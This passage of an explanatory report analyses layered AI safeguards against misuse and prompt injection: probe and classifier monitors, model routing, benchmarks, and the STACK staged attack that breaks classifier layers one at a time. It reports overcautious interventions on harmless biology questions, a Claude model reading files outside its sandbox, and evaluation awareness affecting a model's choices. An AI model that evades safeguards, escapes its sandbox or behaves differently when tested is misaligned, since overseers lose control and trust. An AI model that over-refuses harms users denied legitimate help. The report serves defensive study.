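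A single word can raise a probe's score too much, so Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens during training. Each training example also has only one label for the whole exchange, so if a harmful answer opened with a harmless paragraph, ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating that paragraph as harmless. Anthropic therefore weights each position in proportion to exp(z<sub>t</sub>/τ), where z<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. This gives the harmless opening little weight, but gives high scores in harmless conversations enough weight that the probe learns to avoid false alarms.

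When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores:

z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 z<sub>classifier</sub>

The probe and the classifier together did better than either did alone. They tended to make different mistakes, more so than two ordinary classifiers did.

Anthropic ran this system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of a million requests, it would send about 55,000 to the second stage and refuse about 500. Some of those 500 would presumably be dangerous, so it would refuse less than 0.05% of all requests by mistake.

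### How much better the successor is

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version, this time with eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if, on more than five of the questions, it drew answers at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real requests refused |
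|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the older system added about a quarter to the cost of running Claude, as the 2025 version did, the newest one would add less than 1%.

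The improvement in security is less certain. All three newer systems did better than the old one, but two, five and one jailbreaks are too few to rank them with confidence. They also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties partway through.

Participants attacked the newest system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, but none that got all eight answers. Four jailbreaks had gotten all eight from the system with separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours, and one had done so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

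A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks. Participants found none that got fully detailed answers to every question from the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it. The experts needed considerable effort and automated tools, which a well-funded attacker would also have.

### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker substitute

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Its partners include Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. Dragos, which sells security products for power grids and factories, joined to look for flaws in its own software.

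Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has the full safeguards, while Mythos has some lifted for approved users.

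When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older and less capable model answers it, and the product tells the user about the switch. At launch the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover three areas:

- **Cybersecurity:** exploiting software flaws, and other steps in an attack, such as exploring a network and moving through it.
- **Biology and chemistry:** at launch, most requests on either subject.
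- **Distillation:** large-scale attempts to collect Claude's answers in order to train a competing model.

Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the rule partly because Mythos-class models had become useful for real research. Without special training, they did better than dedicated protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy depends on such work, but the same work could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

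The substitute makes false alarms less harmful, because a student whose homework question triggers the classifier still gets a good answer instead of a refusal. This lets Anthropic make the classifiers much more sensitive. At launch, it reported that they intervened in under 5% of sessions. That rate is far higher than the 0.05% of requests in the earlier test, but a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects.

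This arrangement withholds only the abilities that the stronger model has and Opus lacks. An attacker whose request goes to Opus can still try to jailbreak it, so Opus needs safeguards of its own. The substitute's answers will also become more dangerous as Anthropic replaces it with better models, and by August it was Opus 5.

### A jailbreak and a three-week suspension

Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards extensively before launch. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A testing partner tried harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly worded and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. But each of these tests used a single message. In a brief trial, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak for longer tasks.

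On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US government export control order. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted the order. By 1 July the models were available again, and Fable had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

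The 99% figure applies to a technique Anthropic already knew about. The classifier may do worse against attacks adapted to evade it, as happened with many of the defences Google tested on Gemini.

### Complaints about false alarms

Biologists and doctors had the most to complain about, because Anthropic had chosen to send nearly all their questions to the weaker model. The excessive caution became a running joke, and one observer wrote that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". According to Constantin, users also reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and some sessions stopped mid-task.

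On 6 August, Anthropic announced a change that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution so that people could ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology. The safeguards still cover riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic defended its original caution by citing its own tests, in which the model could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

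Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85% figure may be the August improvement counted again. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his customers wanted to depend less on Claude.

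These percentages measure only how often the safeguards intervened. Readers can't tell from them how many of the remaining interventions are mistakes, or whether more dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic would need to publish the share of dangerous requests caught before and after each change to show that the classifiers had become more accurate and not just more lenient.

Even a low rate of false alarms can make a filter impractical, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) therefore recommends judging detectors by how many attacks they catch when false alarms are kept very low. A detector with good average accuracy can still perform poorly under that condition.

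### Verified users

A classifier usually can't determine from a request who wrote it or why, so Anthropic removes some safeguards for people it has checked. When Mythos 5 launched, Glasswing partners got it without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. Keeping those limits the harm that a dishonest employee or a stolen account could do, and a vaccine laboratory, for example, has no obvious need for help breaking into networks.

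The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are still one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through the Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

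Verification should spare many professionals false alarms without relaxing the rules for everyone. It helps independent researchers and students less, because they may have a good reason for asking but no organisation to apply through. It also requires Anthropic to decide which institutions deserve its strongest tools.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

For years, OpenAI's safety documents have described protections outside the model. Akinrele and Gowda recount that OpenAI combined trained behaviour with external controls and monitoring for GPT-4, and acknowledged in the system card that these protections could be brittle under attack. The GPT-5 card describes protections on what users type, the tools the model uses and its final answers.

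OpenAI began treating its most capable products as potentially able to help a novice cause serious biological harm when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It added a two-stage monitor. The first stage, which OpenAI calls "a fast, topical classifier model" in a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, determines whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of biological dangers and decides whether the user may see it.

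Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's checks whether the request is about biology. Recognising biology should be easier than recognising bad intentions, so OpenAI's first stage is less likely to miss a plainly worded question about a virus. But it also has to send harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the more compute-intensive second stage, and it may miss a request so well disguised that it no longer looks like biology.

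Both designs depend on the first stage, because the second checks only what the first flags. The share of dangerous exchanges that a monitor catches is called its recall. If the first stage caught 95% of them and the second caught 90% of those it received, the whole system would catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Adding a second stage in this way saves money and reduces false alarms, but it can't raise recall above the first stage's.

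OpenAI can also ban people who keep seeking dangerous help. Bans are useful because building a weapon takes many questions, which gives a monitor many chances to catch someone. If a person made ten attempts, even a monitor that caught only half of attempts would miss all ten about once in a thousand cases, provided the attempts were independent. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a working jailbreak will use it again. A banned user may also open another account, so bans work better when a company checks identities.

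Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives some verified users wider access. Life-science institutions can apply for fewer restrictions on biology, and in February 2026 OpenAI introduced a similar programme for cybersecurity work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, and in 2025 it found weaknesses that OpenAI then worked to fix.

OpenAI still combines classifiers with trained refusals in GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker who talks the model out of refusing has to get past the classifiers too.

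### Monitoring and privacy

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Detection requires looking at more than one conversation, because an attacker can divide a project into requests that each look harmless, or refine a jailbreak over several days. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time may never detect the pattern.

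Many businesses don't want AI companies to keep their data. A law firm or hospital may ask for zero data retention, an agreement that the AI company won't store the customer's prompts or the model's answers. This limits what a thief could steal from the AI company, but it also removes the records an investigator would need.

With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' services. It promised to use the data only for safety and never for training new Claude models. It also promised to log every time an employee looks at the data, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic says the records also help it find and reduce false alarms, so the monitoring may benefit people who complain about mistaken interventions.

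OpenAI has long kept developers' prompts and the answers to them for up to 30 days to check for abuse, while offering zero retention to customers it approves. Anthropic's June rule made no such exception for its strongest models.

In September, Anthropic offered businesses an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that automated monitoring runs in the customer's cloud, and that Anthropic analyses some data when it has "substantial evidence" of misuse. Axios reports that Anthropic considers the protection equivalent to zero retention.

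This is a promising compromise, because most conversations never have to leave the customer's control. Its value for privacy depends on what counts as substantial evidence. It may also make some attacks harder to find, because if someone spreads a project across accounts at several companies, each company's monitor would cover only part of it.

### What happened to two million planted secrets

Customers usually can't check whether a provider has deleted their prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how Dragos tried to find out what happens to prompts. The company put canary tokens (fake secrets that raise an alarm when used) into two million prompts. It found breaches at three AI providers, stolen prompts, and providers that had ignored zero-retention settings.

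*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains the method. From July to November 2026, the researchers planted passwords, unique web addresses, references to private code and access keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts. They put each secret in one prompt to one provider and controlled the systems where anyone would try to use it. If someone tried, the researchers knew which route had leaked the secret.

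*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) traced about 2,000 routes between customer and model. Three providers had been breached, and none of them knew until the researchers told them. Attackers used a couple of hundred stolen Amazon keys to make tens of thousands of requests, some within hours of the prompt. One AI laboratory opened planted links from roughly two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention. This shows that the laboratory used the prompts' contents for something other than answering, though it doesn't prove that it stored whole prompts.

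Many of these requests didn't go straight to the company that made the model. A router, a service that forwards requests to different models, may pass a prompt to whichever seller is cheapest, and that seller may pass it on again. Every company along the way can read it. One router sent traffic to a marketplace without disclosing it, and several hundred routes went through a system the researchers couldn't identify. McDaniel warns that a privacy setting binds only the first company in the chain.

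The study is therefore better evidence about routers and resellers than about Anthropic's or OpenAI's direct contracts with large customers. A business that buys directly has fewer companies to trust, but it still has to trust the provider's promise of zero retention. The provider handles the data on its own computers, and the customer has no equivalent of an egress control to enforce that promise.

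KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that OpenRouter, a widely used router, has since removed three providers. McDaniel advises companies to replace any password or key an employee may have pasted into a prompt, and to block such secrets on employees' computers before they reach an AI service. His employer, GitGuardian, sells software that does this, but the advice is sound whatever the AI company's retention policy.

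## How finished products are tested

Customers can't easily check how well a product resists attack. Most rely on attack success rates published by the company or an outside tester, and these rates depend heavily on the test. In 2026 Anthropic published results for one model, Claude Opus 5, in which the share of attempted prompt injections that worked ranged from 0% to 91% across tests with different attackers and different protections switched on.

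To interpret such a rate, a reader needs to know:

- Which layers were on. A result for the model alone doesn't describe a product that also has classifiers and a sandbox.
- What the attacker knew. Someone who has practised on the same task has a large advantage over someone who sends one email and hopes.
- How many attempts the attacker had, and what the testers counted as an attempt.
- What counted as success. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, Gray Swan, the AI security company that hosted it, counted an attack only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user. If the agent stole a file and mentioned this in its answer, the attack failed, although the file was gone.
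- How many harmless requests the protections blocked. A filter that blocks everything stops every attack. Akinrele and Gowda also found that no single injection detector was best in all their settings, so a good result on one kind of traffic may not carry over to another.

Smaller settings, such as whether a model uses extended reasoning, also matter. Dziemian and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for most of the models they tested, although many people use those models with it on. Gray Swan later discovered that some tests it had labelled "without thinking" for Anthropic had run with thinking on, and Anthropic corrected the figures.

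### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

One of the best-known tests of AI agents began as a public competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. Sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and prizes totaled $171,800.

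The researchers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules and a specific harmful result for participants to cause. In one, participants had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14. Other scenarios involved leaking private records, producing forbidden content or adopting a harmful goal. Participants could write to the agent as its user or plant instructions in data it would read, so the competition covered both jailbreaks and prompt injection. An AI judge ruled on each submission first, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes.

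Participants succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly. The success rate per user session was 12.7% overall, with 27.1% for planted instructions and 5.7% for direct messages.

The researchers then turned the best attacks into a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and kept up to five for each combination of scenario and model, which left 4,700 attacks. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works within one, ten or 100 tries. In 2025 a single try was enough in 20 to 60% of scenarios, and for most models ten tries were enough in nearly all scenarios.

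Claude models have quickly become more resistant to attacks since then. The Decoder reported that on a Gray Swan benchmark, apparently this one, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports roughly 0.1% after one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100.

Anthropic calls those 100 attempts "adaptive", but the benchmark's creators describe it as replaying stored attacks. People adapted those attacks to earlier models, not to Opus 4.7. If Gray Swan tested Opus 4.7 this way, an attacker who studied its refusals and revised each attempt might exceed the 5 to 6% success rate.

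### What a hundred attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If an attack has a 0.1% chance of working on each attempt, the chance that it works at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%.

Anthropic measured 5 to 6%, less than 9.5%. Rounding could explain the whole difference, because "roughly 0.1%" could be 0.06% rounded up, which would give 5.8%.

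Differences between scenarios can also lower the figure. Suppose attacks never work in 90% of scenarios and work 1% of the time in the other 10%. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 63% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 6.3% of all scenarios. The other attempts go to scenarios where no attack works. Using similar attacks has the same effect, since if one fails, the next is likely to fail too.

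At a success rate of 4.7% per attempt against Opus 4.5, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, and rounding cannot explain a gap that large. In some scenarios, almost every attack in the collection evidently failed.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first. The formula also doesn't fit a thief who sends one email to a thousand people, because the recipients' agents may all run the same model. At a 0.1% success rate, the email could fail on nearly all of the agents or work on a large share of them, instead of working on about one.

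### The newer benchmark and its scores

By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them. It now uses a benchmark based on the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, which covers only planted instructions. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data, destroying it or spending the user's money. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models.

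These are the results Anthropic published in September 2026, with the figure that 15 independent attempts would give:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against injection, but the others through their public services, which may include such protections. That would favour the other models, so Claude's lead is probably real.

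After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, compared with 0.3% in coding and none when it used other tools. For a company that wants an agent to click through its accounting software, the 4.1% rate is more relevant than the 1.0% average.

Scores from different editions of the benchmark aren't comparable. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. The September test also let Anthropic's misuse classifiers pass some requests to an older model, as they do for customers.

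ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from a German IT company, gives a failure rate of 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on planted instructions and 4.8% for Opus 5. This is probably the same 15-attempt test, since the figure for Opus 5 matches. OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, imply a failure rate of only 0.21%. Even 15 independent attempts at that rate would succeed only about 3% of the time, so the number of attempts can't account for the whole gap. Gray Swan's attacks seem to have been harder for Astra than OpenAI's.

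PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and applies fixed rules to check whether an attack worked. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from showing that attacks succeed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The September scores are a poor guide to these models because results can change considerably between versions. For example, Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was less than a sixth of Fable 5's.

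### Stronger attackers and missing layers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found that attackers who adapted to a defence could usually break it, even when it had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason to test with more than a fixed set of attacks.

For coding tasks, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It recently built a stronger version, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results with and without its scanner for planted instructions:

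| Model and attacker | Attempts that worked, no scanner | Attempts that worked, with scanner | Scenarios broken, no scanner | Scenarios broken, with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, older Shade | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, older Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

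Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but worse against the stronger one. On Fable 5.1, the scanner stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger Shade's attempts that would otherwise have worked, but it kept only two scenarios from being breached. It therefore seems likely to help a great deal against someone who tries once, but very little against someone who can try 200 times unnoticed.

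Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact task in advance and risks detection with each attempt. This reasoning is reasonable for one company's private system, but less so for a widely sold product that an attacker can practise on.

The tests also exposed a conflict between two of Anthropic's protections. Fable's cybersecurity classifier flagged many of the coding tasks and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Against the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, including every one that led to a successful attack on Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

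Fable might not have resisted all the attacks that went to Opus, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Still, testing Fable alone would not have tested the product customers get. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

For browsing, Anthropic tested the agent in Claude Cowork with 110 scenarios and ten attack attempts at each. On Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts worked without the added protections, and none worked with auto mode on. Even with auto mode on, attacks could still work in up to 2.7% of the scenarios an agent might meet, assuming the 110 were a random sample. The attacks had also been developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

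### The UK institute's principles

These tests produce rates, but a company still has to decide whether a rate is low enough. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published principles for making that decision about safeguards against misuse. A company should:

1. State the requirement: what the safeguards must prevent, and who might attempt it. For example, someone with no scientific training and a modest budget should not be able to get detailed help with a biological weapon.
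2. List the safeguards that are supposed to meet it, such as trained refusals, classifiers and account bans.
3. Gather evidence that they do, including from people who try to break them.
4. Plan to reassess after release, when new attacks appear or the model's abilities grow.

The company then has to argue that the evidence is sufficient. If it writes down the requirement first, it can more easily spot tests that don't address it. For example, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with single messages, which didn't cover the long series of requests that building a weapon would take. The UK institute's brief trial of longer tasks came closer to covering this.

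The British and American institutes have both tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. During this work, the American institute, CAISI, hijacked an OpenAI agent. Anthropic gave the institutes access to prerelease versions of its classifiers and let them see their scores. The institutes developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards instead of blocking only that technique.

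The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that some had become much harder to find. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. That is a much bigger obstacle for an amateur, but only about a day's work for a skilled group. Two models are also too few to show how fast safeguards are improving in general.

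### What system cards, bounties and outsiders can find

Companies can run tests that nobody else can, such as switching off one layer at a time, as Anthropic did with its scanner, or giving an automated attacker the model's private reasoning, as OpenAI does for Atlas. They publish many of the results in system cards. But they choose the tests and decide what to publish, and their staff may overlook the same things when testing a product as they did when building it. Anthropic acknowledges that an outside partner, not its internal tests, caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. The partner investigated and found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

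Bug bounties bring in people with different ideas and give them a reason to persist. They are good for estimating how much effort an attack takes, as in Anthropic's classifier programmes, where the results included the hours participants spent. They are weaker evidence when nobody succeeds, because they show only that the participants failed, and the best attackers may have had little reason to take part. About 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed in one public challenge, but Willison (2026) still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

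Bounties also take time to organise. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live bounty, but the company was still setting one up when it released Opus 5 in July.

Independent researchers test products as customers receive them, and often find flaws in how two components interact, such as the one that let a pop-up get around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. A benchmark that sends text to a model would not have revealed that flaw. But one working attack doesn't show how common such flaws are, and researchers usually publish only their successes.

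Safeguards can also interfere with outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Testing with those safeguards on shows what customers experience, but testers need special access from Anthropic to learn what the underlying model can do.

*GreyZone* (2026) compared four automated red-teaming services on ten agent applications with 46 attack scenarios. It checked what each application had done, so a service got no credit for merely eliciting an alarming answer. Together, the four services covered only 18 of the scenarios, so a clean report from one of them would be weak evidence that an application is safe.

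### What companies leave out

In March 2026, VentureBeat compared what the leading developers published about prompt injection. Anthropic gave attack success rates by product and for repeated attempts, while OpenAI and Google left such figures out of their system cards. The omission can matter a lot. OpenAI's card had no equivalent of a test by the testing company Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several messages.

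Anthropic's disclosures also have gaps. Its September results show how many attacks the injection scanner stops, but not how often it flags harmless emails and web pages, so customers can't tell whether it identifies attacks accurately or just flags too much. Google's accounts of its Chrome agent give no overall attack success rate.

Another missing figure is how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic published these numbers but gave little or no estimate of the effect on the model's behaviour. The tests examined the model's own conduct, not its resistance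 to outside attackers, but a similar effect in security tests could make an agent look more careful than it is when handling a customer's mailbox.

Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a related warning to the section on the model's own behaviour: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

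## Do stacked safeguards fail together? Two experiments

A company deciding whether to add another classifier needs to know what share of attacks would get past both the old one and the new one. Multiplying their failure rates gives that share only if the two classifiers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses this calculation to set out the argument for defence in depth. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, but five such techniques that fail independently would all fail together only once in ten billion times.

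Safeguards that share weaknesses don't meet that condition, and two experiments show how far real stacks fall short of it.

### The formula for two layers

Suppose an attack has probability p<sub>1</sub> of getting past the first layer and p<sub>2</sub> of getting past the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that it gets past both:

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

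The first term, p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>, is the probability that both layers fail if they are independent. The second term adjusts this for ρ, the correlation between the layers' failures. If ρ is 0, a failure of the first layer doesn't change the chance that the second fails. If ρ is 1, the layers always fail on the same attacks.

If each layer lets through 10% of attacks, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the square root is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.6, the second term is 0.6 × 0.09, or 5.4%. In total, 6.4% of attacks get past both layers, compared with 1% if the layers were independent.

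Although an independent layer would stop 90 of every 100 attacks that get past the first layer, the second layer still stops 36. OpenAI saw an improvement of about this size when a second copy of its retrained model checked each response, even though the copy presumably shared many of the original's weaknesses.

Correlation also affects harmless requests, but there it is an advantage. If each layer blocks 10% of harmless requests, two layers that block the same ones annoy fewer people than two that block different ones:

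| Correlation | Attacks that get past both layers | Harmless requests that at least one layer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The formula applies when both layers check the same input. It does not account for an attacker who studies the two layers and writes a prompt to get past both.

### STACK: breaking the layers one at a time

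McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of attacker in *STACK*. They built their own safeguards, inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, around Qwen3-14B, an openly available model. The input and output classifiers were both versions of Google's open Gemma 2 model, prompted with instructions and a few examples, and they worked better than openly available classifiers designed for the job.

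The researchers set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests. Few companies could accept such a high rate, so the test favoured the defence.

The researchers first tried three existing attacks that rewrite a request many times without adapting to the safeguards. None succeeded on any request in a set of clearly dangerous ones. The researchers then tried a staged attack, which looked for a weakness in each component separately and combined the results. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests, with up to 40 attempts at each.

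The safeguards were the same in both tests, so the original 0% score showed only that they could stop attacks designed without them in mind. The staged attack could use a different trick against each layer. Even if two classifiers make quite different mistakes, an attacker who finds a mistake in each may be able to exploit both in one prompt.

The safeguards still made the attack harder. The staged attack took 507 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip, and it succeeded less often than a simple attack on the unprotected model. The attack's components sometimes interfered with each other, which made the answers less useful.

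In a second version, the researchers developed the attack against a different set of safeguards and then used it on the original ones. This took only 15 hours of computing and succeeded on 33% of the requests. To save time, they chose the most promising attempts by testing them against individual parts of the target. An outsider might not be able to do that, so their success rate may be lower than 33%.

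McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to:

- Make refusals look the same whichever layer caused them, so that an attacker can't work on one layer at a time.
- Run each request through every stage even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't give the layer away.
- Keep the safeguard models, and close relatives of them, out of public hands.
- Train the safeguards on private data or base them on an unreleased model, so that practising on a public model is less useful.

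The first recommendation has a drawback for honest users. Claude Fable 5's notice that a weaker model has answered helps a biologist recognise a false alarm, but it also helps an attacker learn which layer to target. The second recommendation means paying to generate answers that nobody will see.

The researchers also found weaknesses in the protections of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking each component separately, so the general approach wasn't limited to a small experimental system. But the details may not carry over, since the transferred attack would not have worked against an output classifier that checks an answer while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's does.

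In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in protections built into the model. They removed texts relevant to biological threats from a model's training data, but the model could still use such information if someone included it in a question. Circuit breaking, a further training technique, largely prevented this. Together, the two protections resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. Yet no version withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. This attack is mainly a concern for openly released models, which anyone can retrain.

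### Seven safeguards, two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed, of King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, tested whether different safeguards fail together. They put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, and tried to get each model to carry out 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark.

They used two families of attack. The genetic attack recombines the most promising prompts over many generations. The rewriting attack uses a second language model, which reads the target's reply and revises the prompt it sent. The attackers knew which safeguard they faced and adapted both attacks to it.

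The results for Vicuna are below. The last column covers 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | What it does | Genetic attack succeeded | Rewriting attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard classifier | Uses a separate AI model to label prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation vote | Alters random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority response | 65% | 19% | 20% |
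| Refusal instruction | Encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's internal activity halfway through its layers | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the activity near the start | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly check | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |

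The guard classifier was the only safeguard that helped much against the genetic attack, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The guard had almost no effect on the rewriting attack, which succeeded 19% of the time with the guard and 22% with no safeguard.

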